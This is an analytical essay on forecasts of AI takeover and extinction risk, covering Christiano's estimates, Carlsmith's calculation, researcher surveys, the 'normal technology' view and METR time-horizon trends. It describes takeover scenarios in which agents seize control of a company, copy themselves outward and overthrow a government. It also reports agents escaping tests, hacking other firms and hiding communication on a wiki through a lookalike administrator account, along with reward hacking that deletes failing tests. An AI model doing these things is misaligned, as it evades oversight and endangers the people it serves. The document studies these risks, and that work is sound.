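|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI takeover, at any time | Realistic efforts to prevent it | 22% |
| 2023 | Humanity's future irreversibly damaged within ten years of powerful AI | Realistic efforts to prevent it | 46% |
| September 2026 | Irreversible loss of control within one year | All things considered | 4% |
| September 2026 | Irreversible loss of control within three years | All things considered | 15% |
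| November 2026 | AI takeover within three years | Fastest possible development | About 50% |
| November 2026 | AI takeover within one year | All things considered | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| November 2026 | Superintelligence within one year | No slowdown | About 33% |

Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarises the scenario behind the forecast. A large group of AI agents working inside a company gains effective control of it and copies itself to outside computers. Billions of copies then take over the infrastructure that runs on the internet and overthrow the US government. Christiano thinks this could plausibly happen within 6 to 12 months, but stresses that the timing is very uncertain.

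Poor security makes the scenario harder to stop. Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). If a company slowed down after finding that its newest system was dangerous, an adversary could steal the system or the methods behind it and carry on. He therefore wants companies to pause some of their work on training algorithms until they have fixed their security, though he admits that few people share this view.

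Constantin also reports what had changed his view since September. OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, and he cited work by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, on the speed of recent progress. The mathematical results are strong evidence that AI can do original intellectual work at a speed few people expected, but weaker evidence about takeover. A system can check a proof step by step and learn immediately whether it succeeded, whereas training a better model takes expensive experiments, and nobody can practise overthrowing a government thousands of times. The proofs alone do not show that systems will get past such obstacles, though Christiano thinks they will.

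The argument has hardly changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that, except for the timing, the world Christiano describes is remarkably close to the one he might have outlined in 2016. The new evidence has mostly led Christiano to expect the dangerous systems sooner. Someone who never accepted that such systems would try to take over has little reason to be persuaded by the earlier dates, although the incidents with OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents also bear on that question.

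The change from 4% to about 10% should also not be read as a measured increase, since he said in September that he had no model that could produce precise or stable estimates. The estimates also depend on how the outcome is worded. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, quotes a figure of "maybe 20 percent" for a single year from the Toronto lecture, twice the figure in the interview a week later. But the lecture figure was for misalignment stopping people from going about their lives normally, and it included collateral damage as well as death and enslavement.

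According to the OpenAI Foundation, Christiano joined its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI, and is only a non-voting observer on the company's own board. Someone who thought disaster likely but preventable might well want that job. Wilkins doubts Christiano's sincerity, arguing that someone who believed the forecast would not sit on the board of an AI company. Some commenters under the statement suspected the opposite, that his ties to OpenAI would lead him to soften his statements. Neither suspicion is evidence about whether the forecast is right.

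### The warnings after Jacob Coxon's resignation

Christiano's statement appeared a day after another researcher's warning. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Fortune reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

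In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake. Stanciuc also reports that researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. In *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, Chivers (2026) reports the sharper charge that Anthropic was racing to get there first because it believed itself to be the only responsible company.

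Coxon had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of text. He was therefore well placed to describe the pace of progress and the pressure inside two companies, but less well placed to say how hard alignment is. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is better placed to judge that. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct, that AI could kill all humans, and that he put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was making a sincere effort, but wrote that it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on course to find one.

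Several other people gave similar estimates. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of neural networks, has put the risk at 10% or more. Semafor reports that Hinton called 10% "a not unreasonable estimate" of the risk of human extinction. MIRI quotes him suggesting 10% over 20 years on one occasion, but saying in April 2024 that he actually thought the risk was more than 50%.

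Sceptics suspect that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful. Coxon denied that his posts were a marketing stunt, and it is hard to see how Anthropic gained from an employee's resignation or from its head of alignment science announcing that the company had no plan. The suspicion is more plausible when a chief executive describes terrible dangers and then asks for investment.

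However, the agreement among these researchers is weaker evidence than it looks, because their estimates are not independent. They read the same papers and have the same conversations, several have worked together, and people who already feared AI were more likely to take up alignment research.

### Carlsmith's calculation

An estimate is easier to criticise when its author shows how it was put together. The best-known attempt is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote in 2021 while at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith divided the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps, and gave each a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones had happened:

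1. It becomes possible and affordable to build advanced AI systems that make plans and understand their own strategic position (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build and use such systems (80%).
3. Systems that do not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some systems do seek power in this way, and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
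5. Their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying these gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

or about 5%. Carlsmith thought that step 3 would probably turn out to be false, and step 5 as well. Even so, the total is a one-in-twenty chance of losing the future. A person can therefore disagree with MIRI at several points and still find the risk alarming.

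The result is sensitive to small changes. Raising each of the first five figures by ten percentage points increases the total to about 12%, and lowering each by ten points reduces it to just under 2%. Few people could say confidently whether step 3 deserves 30%, 40% or 50%. Someone who now regards the first two steps as certain, given what has happened since, and keeps Carlsmith's other figures gets 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 10%. Carlsmith's own estimate had risen above 10% by 2022.

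Yudkowsky calls this style of reasoning the multiple-stage fallacy. He argues that almost any event will look unlikely if we divide it into enough steps and give each one a modest probability. His example is a forecast from August 2015, in which Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the 2016 Republican nomination. A 50% chance at each stage gave Trump about a 2% chance overall, but he won the nomination.

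The usual mistake in such cases is failing to update. A candidate who has survived three stages has shown that the initial doubts were wrong, so the fourth stage should look much easier. Carlsmith asked for conditional probabilities to allow for this, but they are hard to judge. To answer step 5 properly, we have to imagine a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage in pursuit of power, and work out what that implies about their abilities and our defences. A list of steps can also leave out other routes to the same end. For example, people might gradually hand over power to AI systems without any costly accident.

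Multiplication can just as easily make the risk look too large. The damage in step 4 might frighten governments into strict controls, which would make step 5 less likely than it seemed beforehand. The list may also omit a necessary step, and adding it would lower the total. Many people are reluctant to assign a probability as low as 1%, even to a claim they find very implausible. If the right figure for step 3 were 2%, in line with Thorstad's doubts about catastrophic goals, the total would be about 0.25%.

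The calculation is still useful because it shows where two people disagree, and so what they should argue about. MIRI and Carlsmith were far apart in 2021 mainly because they disagreed about steps 3 to 5, while people who doubted that AI would ever be capable enough disputed step 1. As AI improves, the dispute over step 1 will be settled, and people will have to argue about the other steps instead.

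### What surveys of researchers can tell us

Well-known individuals may hold unusual views, so it helps to ask a larger group. In October 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, they reported that the median respondent gave a 5% chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least 10%.

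Many optimists shared these fears. About two thirds of the respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists still put at least a 5% chance on extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. It is common in the field to expect AI to go well and still find the risk too high.

The answers were not very coherent, though. Grace and colleagues asked some of the respondents a narrower question, about the chance that people's inability to control AI would cause extinction or disempowerment. The median was 10%, twice as high as for the broader question. Losing control is only one of the ways advances in AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Respondents probably gave a higher number because the narrower question brought a particular story to mind, which makes an event feel more likely.

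The same thing happened with dates. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When asked about automating every occupation, they moved the date to 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the 69-year gap is very hard to justify.

The framing of a question can change estimates by far more than a factor of two. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies ways to improve predictions, asked college graduates how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 2% among those who gave a percentage, and about 1 in 30 million among those who gave odds after seeing examples of very rare events. Most people have no settled belief about such a question, so its form affects their answer. AI researchers know much more about AI than the average graduate but have little more practice estimating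 the probability of extinction.

Only about 15% of the people Grace and colleagues contacted took part in their survey, and those with strong feelings about the future of AI may have been more likely to respond. University College London has surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, but if the same sort of people replied, the larger sample makes the average more precise without making it more representative.

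Publishing at an AI conference doesn't make someone an expert on existential risk. When Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least worried tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. The survey doesn't show why. People may become worried once they understand the arguments, or those who find the arguments silly may not bother to learn the vocabulary.

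Long interviews avoid some of these difficulties because the interviewer can ask what people mean. Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, from universities and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers about explosive growth. The company researchers may have seen stronger systems, or they may have absorbed the beliefs common at their workplaces. Twenty-five hand-picked people can't represent the field, but the interviews do show that the mechanism behind Christiano's forecast worried senior researchers a year before he published it.

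Another approach is the Delphi method, which researchers used with 272 experts in 2026. Participants answer separately, see an anonymous summary of the others' answers, and then answer again. This lets people correct misunderstandings and consider arguments they had missed. It can also pull them towards the middle of the group just because the middle feels safe, so final agreement is only modest evidence that the group is right.

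All these figures are judgements. We can test a weather forecaster's 10% chance of rain by collecting a hundred such forecasts and checking whether it rained on about ten of the days. Nobody can do this for human extinction, which has never happened and could happen only once. A figure of 10% expresses how seriously a researcher takes the danger and roughly how much they would give up to avoid it. Averaging thousands of these judgements does not turn them into an observed frequency.

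Forecasts of AI progress can be checked against events, which gives an indirect test of forecasts of AI risk. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and had them debate for months. By the end, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, with little sign that either group had persuaded the other. The institute had also asked whether an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts gave this an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%, and it happened in July 2025. The experts, who were more worried about extinction, came closer, but both groups had badly underestimated the speed of progress, and skill at forecasting AI's progress in mathematics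 may not carry over to forecasting whether AI systems would turn against people.

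## The view that AI will change society without an existential emergency

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the best-known case that people will not lose control of AI, and their argument doesn't depend on slow technical progress. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" allows for large effects on society. They object to treating AI as a separate species whose intelligence alone will determine the future.

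### How a better model becomes a changed society

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a technical advance to its effects into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies turn it into products. People and organisations decide whether to use the products and then slowly change their habits, rules and institutions to suit them. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* give the example of programming, where language models led to AI code editors, which individuals now use to build simple apps. In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expect transformative effects on the economy and society to take decades.

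Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, illustrate the delay with medicine. AI may well speed up the discovery of drugs, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. Suppose a drug takes 12 years, with 4 for discovery and 8 for trials. If AI makes discovery 100 times faster, patients still wait just over 8 years. In general, if a fraction f of the time goes on work that AI makes s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

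1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is one third, so the overall speedup is about 1.49 and could never exceed 1.5, however good the AI became. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that people should also look for ways to make the trials faster.

The AI Futures Project gives the most detailed reply in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The group also wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which automated research leads quickly to superintelligence. The paper addresses Narayanan and Kapoor's main examples, including a sepsis prediction tool that looked accurate in its maker's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Such failures give hospitals good reason to adopt AI slowly. The paper answers that hospitals are among the most cautious users, and that the boldest users will set the pace. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly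 without waiting for their institutions.

Self-driving cars are another example. The game-playing program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve by driving, collecting data and driving again, but this took more than two decades because crashes can kill people and engineers had to expand testing cautiously. The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. On this view, self-driving cars took so long because AI needs far more data than a person does, and that could change.

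These replies apply to some delays more than others. A self-driving system that learned from less data would need less time on the road, but learning from less data would not shorten a medical trial that has to follow patients for years. The doctors show that individuals can adopt AI faster than their employers, though a doctor who checks a treatment plan with ChatGPT has not changed how the hospital runs. Many people may also use AI for only a small part of their work. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The argument from slow adoption holds up fairly well as an account of the economy.

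### Why they expect people to stay in control

The argument about safety relies on the same stages. In a 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, rather than when they develop it. Companies, regulators and users therefore have many chances to intervene. They say this holds even for AI that improves itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the system. For example, an AI that designs a more capable successor would still need a factory to make products and permission to prescribe drugs.

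Narayanan and Kapoor also think that AI can be controlled without being aligned, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". For instance, a firm might let an AI system prepare payments but require an employee to approve each one. The system could then have the wrong goals and still be unable to empty the firm's account. They can therefore accept that training is unreliable but deny that this leads to disaster.

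MIRI would answer that a superintelligence could get around the employee. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that superintelligence, as usually described, makes sense. They focus instead on power, the ability to change one's environment, which people have always gained by using tools. They therefore think an AI system should be compared with trained people who have AI of their own. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than such people at forecasting events like elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

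The AI Futures Project sees no reason why human abilities should be close to any ceiling, since evolution never selected our ancestors for forecasting elections accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that biology is not the limit they have in mind. They argue that forecasters improve with training, data and software, but soon reach a limit because some of what decides an election cannot be predicted from the available evidence. A thousand times more computing power would help a chess player far more than an election forecaster.

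That is plausible for elections, but a takeover could start with hacking instead of forecasting or persuasion. In hacking, a better attacker may keep finding flaws that others missed. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes the hacking ability that Anthropic found in its Mythos model by March 2026 as "nation-state-level". Defenders can use such models to repair their software, so this does not show that people would lose. But an approval button protects the firm's account only if the AI cannot break into the computer that records the approval.

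### What they now concede about fast progress

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in the 2025 guide that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. They had barely mentioned the subject in their original essay. By November 2026, recursive self-improvement was the first item on the research agenda of STABL, a nonprofit they were founding with the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani. Kapoor and colleagues now say they take it seriously, want early warning of it and expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly.

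Kapoor and colleagues have not conceded that AI would make human institutions irrelevant. They place the debate on a chart, with one axis for how seriously people take AI's potential and the other for how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects. Many chief executives of AI companies take only the potential seriously, and so do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who assume that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle. Other people take only the obstacles seriously and want to protect existing jobs and procedures from AI. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves in the smaller group that takes both seriously.

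They also dispute how close AI is to doing research by itself. Most tests of automated research use tasks where a computer can check success, such as making a program run faster. AI has improved rapidly at these, but Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between these tasks and open-ended work, where someone has to choose a worthwhile question and judge whether the answer is good. In their CRUX project, they asked frontier agents to do open-ended AI research and write papers, which expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected".

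The experiment is good evidence that those agents could not replace a research team. It is weaker evidence about the next generation, so Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat it regularly. A company could also gain a lot from agents that did only the checkable parts of research. Some people who expect superintelligence soon accept part of the criticism. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) responded to a reader who used AI at work every day and saw nothing like the progress Patel described. Patel agreed that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive, but still expects superintelligence by 2030.

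Narayanan and Kapoor have said in advance that neither a breakthrough nor a disappointing model should change anyone's mind about their view. This is consistent, because their claims are about AI's effects rather than its abilities, so the mathematical proofs of 2026 neither support nor refute them. A better test is whether people can restrain AI systems that are already in use.

### Ege Erdil's slower path

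Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind and one of the critics who called MIRI's predictions unfalsifiable, puts more weight on the speed of progress. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought him together with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, whereas Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027.

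Erdil traces most of the gap to one idea, the "software-only singularity". In this scenario, a company has a fixed number of chips and a roughly fixed amount of data from the real world. Its AI systems find more efficient ways to use both, which makes the systems better at finding further improvements. An explosion requires this loop to continue until efficiency has risen by many orders of magnitude. If the loop runs out of improvements early, the company gets a burst of progress and then has to wait for more chips or data. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak for much confidence that the loop would continue, and gives a software-only singularity a 10–20% chance of happening within three years.

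Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that it would probably speed up progress a great deal. He expects AI's current weaknesses, including its need for so much data, to disappear fairly soon afterwards. Erdil counts data among the fixed resources that might stop the feedback loop, whereas Kokotajlo expects the loop to reduce the need for data. Neither can settle this by argument alone, and Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) notes that the data relevant to this question are held inside AI companies.

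The debate also covered the possibility that misalignment would slow self-improvement. A company gains little from an automated researcher that fakes its results, and if people have to check everything, they become the bottleneck again. This could give people more time, but the delay would be greatest when the faults are obvious. A system that did excellent research while hiding a wrong goal would not slow the company.

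Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI systems will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. His timelines seem to have shortened. When Patel interviewed him and Tamay Besiroglu in April 2025, the opening chapter was titled "AGI will take another 3 decades", which implied a date of about 2055. His 2040 date is for full automation, which is not quite the same as AGI, but it is much sooner.

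A 20% chance of an explosion is also worrying. If a quarter of such explosions ended in AI takeover, the risk by this route would be 5% before 2029. Under Erdil's forecast, the risk would be below 1% only if fewer than one explosion in twenty ended that way. Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that the gap between their probabilities is not huge and that the world needs a workable plan in either case, but Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development. They also argued about how AI systems would treat people if the systems vastly outnumbered them, and how well the good behaviour of present models predicts this.

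Other writers doubt the idea of an intelligence explosion or its importance. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) gives a sceptic's account of recursive self-improvement. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) questions whether discussions of AI safety should revolve around such an explosion.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

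Some critics object mainly to the attention the forecasts receive. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argued that officials and researchers with limited resources should spend most of their time on more urgent risks. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, gives misinformation, deepfakes, lost jobs and environmental damage as examples of current harms. The reviewer notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws against such harms, so someone can accept their argument and still want strict rules on deepfakes.

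Other critics object to the language of science fiction. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, complains that the word "rogue" makes good headlines but obscures many important issues. Butterick (2026), in *Big AI to humanity*, calls stories of AI designing a supervirus "primarily a vessel for fear" that do not point towards realistic policy. Butterick represents plaintiffs in eight lawsuits over the use of their work in AI training, and so has a stake in people noticing some harms rather than others.

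But Butterick also finds it plausible that AI systems will hack their way out of containment, because it is already happening. In 2024 he wrote that failed alignment was much more likely to cause a catastrophe than malicious AI. MIRI would agree, since its theorem-proving system has no malice, so much of the disagreement is about tone.

The argument that limited resources should go to present harms first depends on how far away the existential danger is. Brookings said in July 2025 that there was "not a shred of evidence" that agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. If so, putting present harms first would add very little risk. Kapoor and colleagues, who are not alarmists, now report rapid progress on the checkable tasks in tests of automated research, so delaying work on existential risk needs a better defence than it did in July 2025.

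The two kinds of work also overlap. Reward hacking may cause both a chatbot to flatter a distressed user and an agent to delete failing tests. Preventing it would protect users now and might reduce the danger from stronger systems later. Brookings itself says that work on today's misalignment might provide clues to the larger problem.

The overlap is far from complete, because research on hidden goals does not help someone who has lost a job, and legislatures have limited time to address both problems. Policies can also conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology, whose likely harms include inequality. For example, a rule that restricted powerful AI to a few approved companies might reduce the chance of an AI takeover but make those companies even more dominant.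 Someone who thinks a takeover is very unlikely has good reason to oppose such a rule.

### Systems that never leave the company

Slow adoption protects society only if the danger comes through wide deployment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes the time until AI has some effect on the physical world from the time until the "point of no return", after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. The evidence from hospitals and self-driving cars shows how long physical effects take. It would predict the point of no return only if AI had to spread through the economy before it could take control.

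The AI Futures Project's main reply to the argument from slow adoption is that an AI company can use a new model for months before releasing it. The model might write the company's code, run its experiments and help to train its successor before any hospital has heard of it. AI companies face little regulation, know better than anyone how to use AI, and already use their own latest models. In the drug example, two thirds of the time went on trials that AI could not shorten, but a new model needs no comparable trial before it can help write the code that trains the next one.

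A company still faces other delays, because it needs chips and time to run experiments. But these are the limits Erdil relies on, and they don't depend on customers being cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor's case therefore needs an argument like Erdil's to cover what happens inside the companies.

The escapes from tests in the summer of 2026 showed that AI systems can affect outsiders without being widely adopted. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, agents had begun breaking loose within OpenAI in May, two months before they hacked other companies. Moody describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while they worked on their tasks. They made an account that looked like the administrator's by replacing one Latin letter with a nearly identical Cyrillic one. OpenAI apparently knew about this for months before it became public.

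These agents did not come close to a takeover. The wiki episode might even support Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because the agents had to use outside websites and accounts, where people could find their traces. The late disclosure fits their view less well. If risks arise at deployment, regulators and other companies should have many chances to intervene, but they cannot do so when they have not heard about the problem.

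Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the important limits on an AI system lie outside it. Even a system that secretly controlled an AI company would depend on power stations and banks, and would face governments that could cut it off. The AI Futures Project replies that a superintelligence could influence officials to remove some of those limits. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion implies that this would be hard. If the system could also hack, it would have another way around the limits.

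Proponents of this view could also count an AI company's internal use of its own models as a kind of deployment, since a company that lets a model run its experiments has adopted it just as a hospital might. The same controls would then apply, including limits on what the model can reach and human approval for risky actions. But adoption would no longer be slowed automatically, as it is across the economy, where thousands of organisations each have their own reasons to hesitate. Inside the leading companies, a few managers would have to hold back while their competitors did not, unless someone outside had the right to inspect the companies and make them hold back.

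## Is AI ability growing exponentially?

AI ability has no natural unit, so the answer depends on what researchers choose to measure. Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, give a score out of 100, which can't keep doubling for long. METR's time horizon has no such ceiling, because it measures ability in hours of human work. Most claims that AI ability is growing exponentially rely on this measure.

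### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given chance of success, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the idea and found that the time an expert needs for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed. AI agents often had the skills for each step but failed to complete enough steps in sequence.

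METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity attempt each task as quickly as they can, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It uses the geometric mean, so times of 2 hours and 8 hours average to 4.
2. The model attempts each task six times with suitable tools. A program scores the results, and METR's staff review suspicious runs for cheating.
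3. METR fits a curve to show how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.
4. The horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%.

We can write the curve as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a human expert needs, h is the horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Its chance of success was 50% on 14-hour tasks and 80% on one-hour tasks, which makes β about 0.53. The curve is therefore shallow. The model would fail a fifth of one-hour tasks, but it would also complete about a quarter of 100-hour tasks.

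The horizon measures how difficult a task is, though people often misread it as the time an agent can work on its own. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. A 40-hour horizon would not mean that a model could replace an employee for a week, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. The people METR timed also had no prior knowledge of the project, so they resembled new hires more than experienced staff.

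### How fast the horizon has grown

In March 2025 METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it grows about 3.3-fold a year (2^(12/7)). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, an update from January 2026, used more tasks and found a faster recent trend.

| Models included | Doubling time | Confidence interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
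| Since 2019 | 196 days | 162–223 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 107–161 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | Not given | 17-fold |

METR still rounds the 196 days to seven months. The intervals for the first two rows come close but do not overlap, so the speed-up is probably real, but they are consistent with anything from 4.8-fold to 10.6-fold growth a year since 2023.

The choice of rate soon makes a large difference. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, slightly below Todd's figure. After a year, that horizon would reach 39 hours (roughly one working week) if it doubled every seven months, or 83 hours (about two working weeks) if it doubled every 131 days. After two years, the figures would be about 130 and 570 hours, a gap of about eleven working weeks, up from one a year earlier.

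The starting point is even less certain than the rate. The interval around the 12-hour estimate runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so after a year of growth at the slower rate, the figure could be anywhere between 17 and 217 hours.

The slower rate has already proved too low in one test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. Doubling every seven months would give 3.3 hours a year later, which is below the interval for Opus 4.6. Doubling every 131 days would give 6.9 hours, which is inside it. This is only modest support for the faster rate, because METR fitted that rate partly to models released during the same year.

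Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always raise difficulty by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) fitted a more flexible curve to the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily for longer ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o had a horizon of about 5 minutes in May 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour nine months later. Much of that gain was in the range where difficulty hardly rose, so part of the speed-up that METR found may come from measuring ability by task length.

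### An index that rises by points

The research group Epoch AI combines 37 benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. In September 2026, Epoch estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year over the previous two years. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 in November, ahead of that trend.

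A single score hides a lot of variation. In September, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software alone, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164. Epoch also revises its scores, and by November its newsletter put GPT-6 Astra at 169.

Fourteen points a year sounds like steady growth, whereas a doubling time sounds explosive, but the two could describe the same progress. A mathematics index in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) shows how. It gives the chance that a model answers a question correctly as

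P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The odds of success, P/(1 − P), are then e^(a(θ − b)). If θ rises by the same number of points every year, the odds grow by the same factor every year.

Suppose the model's odds of success start at 1 to 9 and triple each year. Its chance of success goes from 10% to 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. This growth is linear in points and exponential in odds, while in percentages it speeds up and then slows down. METR's curve has the same form, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of θ, so a horizon that doubles at regular intervals would also be a straight line in points.

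Lewis (2026) takes this problem further in *General capability*, arguing that no measure of AI ability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, as degrees on a thermometer always represent the same change in temperature. Without such units, we can't say that progress is exponential, or even that it is speeding up. Benchmarks may show that one model is better than another without showing how much better. Fithian found a stretch of METR's scale where the units are too small, which supports Lewis's argument.

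Progress can also be measured in money, which has proper units. Epoch estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Todd prefers to track revenue. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and in early 2026 it was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold.

The growth in AI companies' combined revenue looks superexponential, but this could happen without any company's growth speeding up. Suppose one company has revenue of $10 billion that grows 3.5-fold a year and another has $1 billion that grows 10-fold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total each year. Todd thinks something like this happened as Anthropic caught up with OpenAI. Revenue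 also measures what customers will pay for, which depends on convenience and marketing as well as ability.

### Testing for acceleration

In a study published in April 2026, Epoch examined whether progress had sped up on four measures: its own index, METR's time horizon, the mathematics index, and an index built from WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch used the logarithm of the time horizon so that exponential growth would appear as a straight line.

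Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. One used separate lines for ordinary models and for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in text before answering.

A flexible curve can always fit past data closely, so Epoch tested each curve on data that had not been used to fit it. For the time horizon, Epoch fitted the curves to models released up to January 2024 and predicted the later ones. It then added one more model, fitted the curves again, and repeated this until the data ran out. The main score was the typical error over the following six months. Epoch also checked whether leaving out a few data points would change which curve ranked first, and it tried four ways of choosing which models to include.

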